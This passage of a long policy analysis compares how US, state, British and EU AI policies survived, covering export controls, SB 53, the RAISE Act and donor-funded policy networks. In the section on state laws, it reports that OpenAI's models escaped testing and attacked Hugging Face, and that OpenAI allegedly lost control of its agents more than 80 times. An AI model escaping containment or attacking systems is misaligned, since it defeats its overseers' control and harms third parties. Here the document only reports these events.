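Other agencies could have done some of this work. The NSA employs many more hacking experts than the institute does, and Trump gave it the deciding role in June. NIST is only one of several bodies that the lead agencies must consult under the order, which does not mention the institute, nor did Biden's. If Lutnick had closed the institute in 2025, the NSA could probably have been testing models' cyber abilities by the autumn of 2026. But the agency is less suited to testing for biological and chemical dangers, and some companies would have hesitated to give their unreleased models to an intelligence agency.

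Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the planned order as an extension of the institute's agreements, made largely by "bolting on a coordination function". They seem right about the order's origins. The institute most likely saved the government several months, and longer in areas other than cybersecurity. If Anthropic's account of the institute's findings is accurate, the institute may also have helped end the dispute over export controls, because Commerce needed a technical opinion from someone other than the company.

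### What a later president could undo

Everything the administration added in 2026 rests on executive action or on promises. A new president could revoke the June order and dissolve the task force in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order, and any company could leave the Accord. The NSA's threshold would be even easier to change, because it is classified and few people would know it had changed.

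The danger exists between elections too. In May 2026 a telephone call helped to stop an order that the Treasury Secretary and others supported. The order went ahead less than two weeks later, with its access period cut by two-thirds. Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that as long as policy was made this way, stability would have to come from Congress.

The May agreements would stay in force if the June order were revoked, because they came before it and do not depend on it. The 2024 agreements survived in the same way in January 2025. The auditors may matter more in the long run. If the six companies hire them by the end of December, the auditing firms will be earning money from the Accord and will have a reason to defend it, although the companies they audit will be paying them.

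## How slower-built institutions and laws fared

Judging whether speed made the executive order fragile requires comparing it with other policies, because one order that lasted less than fifteen months is too little evidence. The comparison should include policies that took years to build and policies that governments made just as quickly and then kept. About ten such cases come from Washington, the states, Britain and the European Union (EU) in the same few years.

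### NIST's Risk Management Framework

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, part of that year's defence bill, Congress ordered NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and two-thirds of each chamber overrode him. NIST then spent two years on drafts, workshops and public comments from more than 240 organisations, and published the framework in January 2023.

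The NIST AI Risk Management Framework explains how an organisation can find, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems. Its entry in the OECD's policy database, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), classes it as voluntary and non-binding. Companies therefore had little reason to lobby against it.

The Trump administration kept NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), but its July 2025 action plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The web edition still carries the original text, under a notice that a revision is in progress.

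NIST is also developing security controls for AI systems, partly to help organisations adopt the framework, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. In 2025 Texas, a Republican-run state, passed an AI law that gives companies a defence against some claims if they follow NIST's generative AI companion to the framework. NIST wrote that companion because Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required it to.

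The companion took nine months to write and the framework took two years, yet both survived. They come from the same agency and neither is binding, which probably protected them more than the length of the consultation did.

### Chip export controls

Export controls on AI chips do bind companies. They rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Trump signed after it passed with large majorities from both parties. The act gives the president permanent authority to restrict exports for national security. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also drafted the reporting rule for AI developers, decides which chips need a licence. Congress exempted these decisions from the usual requirement to consult the public first, so an administration can change the rules quickly.

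In October 2022, Biden's administration restricted China's access to the most advanced chips and to the machines that make them. The rules began to take effect within days, and four years later they are still the foundation of American policy on these exports.

Biden's last big chip rule failed. In January 2025, a week before he left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip licences and restricted exports of some model weights. Industry and allied governments protested. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, but left the details open, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026.

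The same agency issued both rules under the same statute. But by 2022 both parties wanted to keep advanced chips from China, whereas the diffusion rule also limited sales to friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland, and Biden left his successor to enforce it.

Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within earlier limits, but it allowed them again that summer. In December he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200. The Bureau's default had been to refuse licences for such sales, but from January 2026 it judged each application separately.

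The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) lists the main conditions. A seller must show that the exports will not leave American customers short of chips, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chip imports the day after the Bureau released the rule. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so those bound for China would have to enter the United States for testing, and the tariff would in effect give the government a share of each sale.

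The change was narrower than it sounds. The Bureau still presumed it would refuse re-exports of the same chips to China from third countries (Covington, 2026). China may not have wanted the chips anyway. A note in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cites Trump's adviser David Sacks as saying that China was "rejecting" the H200.

In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing time abroad on chips they could not import. The new rule requires a licence if an exporter knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H200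 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them, a small number for a modern AI data centre.

The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Lutnick saw a higher risk that buyers would pass them on. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) notes that Commerce again used its power under the 2018 Act to skip prior notice and comment. Although Commerce issued the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes it to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is part of the White House.

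Republicans who worry about China were pleased. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar called the rule an important step.

The power to control chip exports has therefore lasted, but the government has changed how it uses that power at least four times in two years. The 2018 Act lets the president impose controls but does little to keep any particular control in place.

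### CISA

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had nearly everything the institute lacked. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security had wanted for years to turn their cybersecurity division into a full agency. Congress passed a law to do so in November 2018, without objection from either party, and Trump signed it. By 2024 CISA had a budget of about $3 billion and more than 3,000 employees.

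CISA then lost much of its Republican support. Trump fired its first director, Chris Krebs, in November 2020 after Krebs vouched for the security of the election Trump had just lost. Republicans also accused the agency of censorship because of its work on election misinformation. After Trump returned to office, the agency stopped that work, and during 2025 it lost about a third of its staff through dismissals, buyouts and resignations. The Senate confirmed no director that year. In November 2026 Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data company Palantir, according to a headline in Nextgov.

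Because CISA was created by statute, Trump could not abolish it alone. It still existed in June 2026, when he gave it a part in testing the hacking abilities of frontier models. But the statute did not protect the jobs of its experienced staff, and Republicans in 2025 were not bound by the unanimous support CISA had received in 2018.

Another cybersecurity law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about attacks. Both parties supported it, but it had a ten-year expiry date and lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, during a government shutdown. Congress has since relied on short extensions. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the House's draft Great American AI Act would have extended the law until fiscal 2035. The bill to codify the institute also has an expiry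 date, so it could lapse in the same way if enacted.

### California, New York and Colorado

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, grew out of a failed bill. In February 2024 state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model completely. The industry fought it hard, and critics cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that its fixed computing threshold could eventually catch routine models while missing smaller, dangerous ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and commissioned an expert report.

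Wiener returned with a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It mainly requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns (Center Forward, 2026). The law targets catastrophes, which it defines as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

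The law lost much of its force in the nineteen months between the first bill and the signing of the second. The shutdown requirement disappeared. Legislators added mandatory independent evaluation in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, describes the law as weakened by industry lobbying. But Newsom had already vetoed a stronger bill, so the realistic alternative was probably no law.

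New York moved faster, partly because it could borrow from California. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, about three months after its introduction, and only one state senator voted against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Like California's law, the final version lacks the mandatory independent evaluation that was proposed earlier.

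Both laws also use a high computing threshold to decide which models count as large. CSIS traces the use of such thresholds in American state bills to Biden's 2023 order. The states have kept this method even though Trump ended the federal duty to report on large models.

The state laws have since gained support. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the company's own models escaped from testing and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point". Illinois enacted a third law in mid-2026, which includes the independent audits that California and New York had dropped (MultiState, *State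 AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

KPMG (2026) suggests that the three laws could become a national standard in practice. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, this could happen because a company that builds one model for the whole country will probably follow the strictest common rules everywhere.

Enforcement is less settled. In September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing models without risk assessments it had promised to publish, which may have violated SB 53 (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, and it also accuses the company of obstructing its investigations (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). The state alleges that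 OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

But the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, neither of which was written for AI. The nuisance provision dates from 1872. SB 53 could still matter, because California can use its unfair-competition law against companies that break other statutes.

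New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register with the state's financial regulator by that date, and Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) describes the unit as part of a wider crackdown by states. There is already a proposal to add state-licensed audits and possibly limits on developers' computing power (StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026)).

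Colorado's experience fits the fragility claim much better. In May 2024 its legislature passed a broad law against discrimination by AI, four weeks after the bill was introduced and mostly with Democratic votes. Governor Jared Polis signed it with stated reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. They postponed and then repealed it. Sequeira (2026) notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the federal government was still attacking the law in July 2026, after its repeal.

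Colorado's law was rushed and demanding, and it is hard to tell which weakened it. It covered any company that used AI for important decisions about people, from hospitals to small employers, so it had far more potential opponents than a law covering a handful of AI developers. Colorado has since adopted narrower requirements for companies that use AI in areas such as employment.

### Washington's attempts to block the states

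The first serious attempt to stop the states was a ten-year moratorium on enforcing their AI laws, which House Republicans put into Trump's main tax and spending bill in May 2025. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Republican governors and attorneys general objected alongside Democrats. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, then abandoned it.

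On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted with the majority after his compromise collapsed. But the moratorium's supporters could not find 50 reliable votes in a Senate their party controlled.

Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states whose AI laws were more than "minimally burdensome". He also told the Commerce Department to list objectionable laws, and threatened to withhold broadband and other grants from states that had them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with a federal statute, and Congress had not passed an AI statute for the state laws to conflict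 with.

The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that six months later, the White House had given no sign that it had sued a state under the order or withheld any money. States had introduced more AI bills than the year before, some of them from Republicans, and the Illinois bill passed almost unanimously. State legislators had become more cautious, but the AP attributes this to earlier vetoes by governors who thought broad AI bills were too hard on the industry.

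The state laws are still under threat. The Justice Department created another AI task force in November 2026, but Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, describes its job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement and liaising with the Super Intelligence Force, not suing states. Congress is a bigger danger because it clearly has the power to override state laws. It was far from agreeing on any AI rules in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

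### Britain's institute

Britain built its institute as quickly as the United States did. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models with £100 million in initial funding. In November, the same week that Raimondo announced the American institute, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Like its American counterpart, it had no statute. Ministers created it inside a government department, and their successors could have closed it the same way.

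Labour kept Britain's AI Safety Institute after replacing the Conservatives in July 2024, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Less than four months later, the US government removed "safety" from the name of its own institute. Both new governments kept the testing of dangerous capabilities but moved away from the language used in 2023.

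The American and British institutes had very different budgets. Britain spends around $80 million a year on its institute, judging by the AP's comparison of the two budgets, carried by ABC News. The United States has an economy several times larger and most of the leading AI companies.

The British and American institutes are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Their governments set them up in the same month, by executive decision and for much the same work, and both countries later changed ruling party. Speed therefore cannot explain why the British institute ended up with eight times as much money. Sunak had given it a large budget from the start, before it had a track record. Labour also did not object to the institute, and its election manifesto had promised to regulate the most powerful models.

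Britain's political system helped as well. A prime minister with a majority can usually get a budget through Parliament, and most senior civil servants stay when the government changes. An American institute modeled on the British one would still have needed funding from Congress.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with support from the main groups of left, right and centre. It entered into force that August as a regulation, which applies directly in every EU country. The Commission would have to propose a repeal, and both Parliament and the member governments would have to agree to it, so no single election could undo the Act.

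The Act took more than three years to pass, but some of its most important rules for frontier AI were added late in that process. The 2021 proposal sorted uses of AI by risk and placed the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. It had no rules specifically for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the EU "scrambled to modify" the Act, in CSIS's words, and negotiators agreed on rules for these models in December 2023. The new rules require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft.

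Those later additions have taken effect on schedule. The duties began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The older core of the Act has had more trouble. Most duties for high-risk uses were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. Dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these duties until December 2027 at the latest for some systems and August 2028 for others.

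The high-risk rules are difficult partly because they apply to so many businesses, as Colorado's law did. The rules for general-purpose models apply to a few large developers, many of which had already promised to do similar things. CSIS finds that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law. The GW Regulatory Studies Center compares the EU Act with the House's draft Great American AI Act and suggests that the narrower American approach may last longer. The Commission's proposed delay fits that suggestion, although the Act's majority in Parliament and its protection against quick repeal are much stronger than anything AI policy has in Washington.

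### Comparing the cases

The table adds the 2023 order and the American institute to these cases. A policy counts as quick if it took less than a year from its public launch or introduction to its creation or signing. "Early support" means substantial backing from both main political sides when a government created the policy or soon after, so CISA counts as having had it despite what happened later.

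| Case | Took more than a year? | Did a statute create or require it? | Early support from both sides? | Outside White House control? | Standing in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | No | No | No | No | No |
| American institute | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk Management Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2022 chip rules | Unclear | No, only permitted it | Yes | No | Yes, much amended |
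| Diffusion rule | Unclear | No, only permitted it | No | No | No |
| CISA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with far fewer staff |
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| RAISE Act | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, effective January 2027 |
| Colorado's 2024 law | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| British institute | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Eight of the eleven are standing. The next table shows how that share varies with each feature.

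| Feature | Standing with it | Standing without it |
|---|---|---|
| Took more than a year | 4 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Statute created or required it | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Early support from both sides | 7 of 7 | 1 of 4 |
| Outside White House control | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 |

Cross-party support is the factor most closely associated with survival. SB 53 is the only policy that lasted without it, and California's Democrats did not need Republican votes to pass or keep it. Slower-built policies also tended to survive, which gives some support to the fragility claim. But three of the four slow cases also had cross-party support, as did all three of the quick ones that lasted. Building slowly may help mainly by giving supporters time to win over opponents.

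Age and money are much worse predictors of survival. CISA was the oldest body in the comparison and had by far the largest budget, yet it suffered the deepest cuts, while the Risk Management Framework, which needs very little money, survived. A budget mostly determines how much work a surviving institution can do, as the two institutes show.

None of this is strong evidence. Eleven cases, chosen because they are well known and close to the subject, are not enough to separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. Including the Office of Technology Assessment, for example, would change the result, because Congress closed it even though it had a statute and a board split equally between the parties. The cases are also not independent, since New York borrowed from California and the two chip rules share a statute. Some of the ratings are debatable, especially those for how much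 early support each policy had.

The biggest problem is that mildness could explain both the support and the survival, since milder measures attract support from both parties and give opponents less reason to attack them later. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while more modest ones, closer to what companies already did, became law. The 2023 order doesn't fit this explanation well, because its reporting duty placed little burden on companies and Trump revoked it anyway.

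White House control over a policy matters more for what the policy contains than for whether it exists. Trump's administration changed all six federal cases: it revoked the 2023 order, dropped the diffusion rule, renamed the institute, ordered edits to the framework, rewrote the chip rules and cut CISA. It had no such control over the other five. Colorado repealed its own law. The governors of California and New York signed theirs after the moratorium had failed in the Senate, and Trump's December 2025 order has not undone either law.

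## What happened to the people and organisations funded to shape policy

Donors worried about advanced AI began paying for policy expertise in Washington years before the executive order on AI or the AI Safety Institute existed. They funded research centres, training programmes and the salaries of staff in Congress and the agencies. A president cannot revoke any of this by executive order, but it has little effect unless people in power still listen to the experts and are willing to hire them.

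### What the donors paid for

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main funders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many people in the movement think AI could cause a catastrophe.

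The biggest early grants went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists a founding grant of $55 million in January 2019, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists a three-year grant of $38.92 million in August 2021. CSET also found other donors, but the October 2024 grant listed in the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* was much smaller, at $275,000.

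RAND, a much older research organisation that does a lot of work for the military, received gifts to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who had been CSET's founding director and then worked in Biden's White House. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* covers $5.5 million in April 2023, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* covers another $10.5 million that October. Matheny used part of each gift to train people for policy work. After Trump's return, RAND received a further $2.5 million in May 2025 for much the same purposes (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*).

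Fellowships put experts into government. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for that year's group in its Technology Policy Fellowship. The original call for applications, which Coefficient Giving keeps on its website, offered fellowships of up to two years and was open to people with no policy experience.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, runs the best-known programme of this kind. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon got $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy, possibly the same grant, and $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. By the newspaper's count, Horizon placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others went to the Defense and Commerce departments, the White House, and the Heritage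 Foundation, a leading conservative think tank.

### The Politico article of October 2023

On 13 October 2023, less than three weeks before Biden signed the 2023 order, Politico published "How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington". According to Fortune's (2023) summary, Open Philanthropy, which had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in important congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows' focus on long-term risks would divert Congress from more immediate rules for technology companies.

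Open Philanthropy published its grants with dates and amounts, so Fortune overstated the case when it called this influence covert. But few people who dealt with a fellow would have thought to look up the grants.

In its defence, Horizon says it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology, and leaves fellows' work entirely to their hosts. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments about AI. Even if all of this is true, the donors can still have influence, because they decide which kinds of expert an office can get for free. An office with a free biosecurity specialist and no free labour lawyer will probably do more on biosecurity.

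Moskovitz's investments made the arrangement look worse. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that he was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, said of Horizon's fellows that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". The worry about conflicts is fair, but effective altruists tend to support policies such as chip export controls, which cost parts of the industry a lot of money.

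Republican Senator Ted Cruz cited the Politico article in a letter of 1 July 2024 to the head of the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). The critics in the article had worried that the fellows would produce too little regulation of technology companies, whereas Cruz thought the 2023 order would produce too much and would protect established companies from competition.

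Senator Cruz sent similar letters to three other agencies, asking whether they had used outside staff to carry out the order. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* explains that he asked because the White House had said agencies had finished every required action, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. The low number of hires was a reason to ask, but existing employees could have done the work.

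Cruz had more evidence when he wrote to Matheny that September to ask for a detailed account of RAND's role in drafting the order, a request reported in Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024). At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny had claimed that RAND's analyses "informed" new export controls and an important executive action due the following week. This is the best evidence that a donor-funded group influenced the 2023 order, but it comes from a leader praising his organisation's work to its own staff, and "informed" could mean anything from supplying a threshold to being one of many things officials read.

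By November 2025 opponents were attacking the funding itself. David Sacks said that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate, according to Fortune (2025). He cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. This is weak evidence because the two countries differ in so many other ways. Republicans' concern about AI had also fallen since 2023, while the donors were spending heavily. The funder replied in the same article that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits.

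The Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a hostile report from a populist conservative group, accuses the effective altruist network of copying California's frontier AI law in Utah, Nebraska, Florida and Georgia. State legislators often borrow one another's bills without help from donors, as New York's did. Republicans dominate all four legislatures, so if such bills are spreading there, some Republicans presumably like them.

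### Where Biden's AI staff went

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in March 2025, a month after leaving. She had overseen the institute's testing agreement with the company (Insurance Journal, 2025). Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* gives her title as Head of Beneficial Deployments. The Daily Beast lists other Biden administration officials who joined Anthropic, including Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, became an adviser to the company.

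These moves gave Sacks material for criticism. In a post that drew nearly 60 million views, he wrote that Biden's AI staff had gone straight to Anthropic when the administration ended, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026).

Several of the most prominent people joined the AI industry, but most did not. Pirate Wires looked at 35 former Biden staffers who had worked on AI policy and found that most of the top ones had gone to universities and think tanks. Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) names 98 former senior officials in the AI industry, including 14 at Anthropic, which was not the most common destination. That count cannot show what share of Biden's AI staff joined the industry, because the project searched for officials who had gone to AI companies, investors and consultancies, whatever they had worked on before.

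The project, which opposes corporate influence on government, tracks these people because it expects them to hold power again under a Democratic president. If it is right, much of the expertise of 2023 and 2024 could return to government. For now, a connection with Anthropic can end a government career, as it reportedly did for Collin Burns at the institute.

Some connections look worse than they are. The Washington Examiner obtained records showing that Matheny, while at the White House, recruited Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and almost all of CSET's money at the time came from Open Philanthropy, but the government reimbursed Georgetown every month. Buchanan says he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.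 He adds that Trump has used the same law to hire AI experts.

### Who kept access after January 2025

Trump's action plan of July 2025 included several ideas that safety donors had supported for years. It called for testing by the institute and for research into how models work internally and how to control them. It also recommended that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and that officials explore ways to verify the location of advanced chips, which would make smuggling harder. It did not revive the duty on developers to report large training runs.

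This overlap does not prove that the donors' groups influenced the plan. The White House had received more than 10,000 public comments, so somebody could claim credit for almost every idea in the plan. Being included in the plan also did not guarantee action. The White House science office still had not replaced the DNA screening rules by autumn 2026.

The clearest route into the text was through Dean Ball, who did much of the drafting as a White House adviser and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology think tank. He had criticised SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. That probably made it easier for him to persuade Republicans to support testing and biosecurity than it would have been for anyone who had worked on the 2023 order.

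The Institute for Progress, a think tank founded in 2022, also had contacts in both parties. Its co-founder Caleb Watney had worked at the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to centrist Democrats, and at two free-market organisations, R Street and the Mercatus Center. The think tank works on immigration and scientific research as well as AI. Watney explains in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that this breadth helps because a congressional staffer who worked with the think tank on skilled visas may be the person it needs a year later on science funding. Someone who works only on AI risk has fewer chances to build such relationships.

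The Institute for Progress's effect on policy is harder to establish. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) credits it with an "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact", meaning changes that would not have happened without it. But Coefficient was an early funder of the think tank and had just hired its co-founder, and the announcement gives no examples.

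CSET's people have a better-documented success from before the reversal. Its former staff helped to make the 2022 chip controls on China, which have outlasted their time in government, in large part because Republicans have their own worries about China. The Washington Examiner cites Semafor's description of Buchanan as one of the key architects of Biden's chip controls, and then reports that Trump rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports". This can only mean the diffusion rule, because the 2022 controls remain.

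The evidence about Horizon shows where fellows worked and what they worked on, but not what difference they made. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Congress left the bill out of the final defence act. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill.

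Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written for donors, states that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. If so, the fellowships have been very good at starting careers. Those careers may be the most lasting result of the donors' funding, even if nobody can trace a particular law to them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) worked to stay acceptable to Republicans. When the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, MacKenzie wrote in ARI's press release that NIST's work on evaluating frontier AI had begun under the first Trump administration. This gave that administration more credit than it was due, since the institute signed its first testing agreements in 2024, but it gave Republicans a way to regard the institute as theirs. ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, founded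 the Public First campaign network with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. ARI has organised coalitions and shaped arguments in Congress, but Congress has not passed the statute ARI has wanted for the institute since 2024.

Some groups closely associated with the 2023 order withstood the policy reversal. RAND kept its donor and its training programme. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the British group that Cruz wanted the Justice Department to investigate, planned to expand in Washington in 2026, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Cruz had objected to the group's lobbying of lawmakers and officials and to an AI policy conference it helped host in San Francisco, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024).

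The Center for AI Policy, which had lobbied for licences for the most advanced models, fared worst. It ran out of money and closed in 2025. It had built relationships with offices in both parties, so partisanship does not explain the closure well. Its former staff blame both their own hiring mistakes and donors who preferred research to lobbying.

The subject of these groups' advice seems to have mattered at least as much as their contacts. Officials in Washington stayed open to advice on China, cyberattacks, biosecurity and research. But no group persuaded the administration to restore the reporting requirement, not even those with good Republican connections.

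### What the funders changed

In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive called the previous year's policy progress "disappointing" and admitted that he had not predicted how strongly opponents would organise (Berger, 2025). He thought some opposition was to be expected, because AI had become so valuable and no large public harm had occurred. But he wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped in avoidable ways, such as with the original version of SB 1047, which had mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents. He also thought the hostility of open-source developers had been damaging.

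Berger dates the loss of political appetite to 2024, when Biden was still president. The Senate's 2023 AI forums had led to no meaningful legislation, and a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047. This suggests that the change of party doesn't explain everything. It fits better with the idea that alarm had faded while the money at stake grew.

Some advocates responded by lowering their aims. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, had wanted comprehensive federal regulation by the end of 2025. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, he concluded that the movement had lost a lot of valuable time that year. He now hopes to remove 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort he would have wanted in a slower-moving world, and is not sure even this is possible.

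In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that Watney would run its American AI policy work. He took over from Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the founding grant to CSET and recommended gifts to RAND. The handover was planned, since Muehlhauser had helped to recruit Watney, but it put the work under someone whose career had been in cross-party think tanks.

Watney argues that when one faction becomes too closely identified with an idea, the other side often defines itself by opposing it, and the next administration dismantles what the last one built. He wants AI institutions to have enough support in both parties that each new administration inherits and revises them. He also wants groups to have detailed, well-vetted proposals ready for the next crisis. Ready proposals would have made less difference than bipartisan support in 2023, when NIST's framework and many other proposals already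 existed and advocates mainly lacked Republican support.

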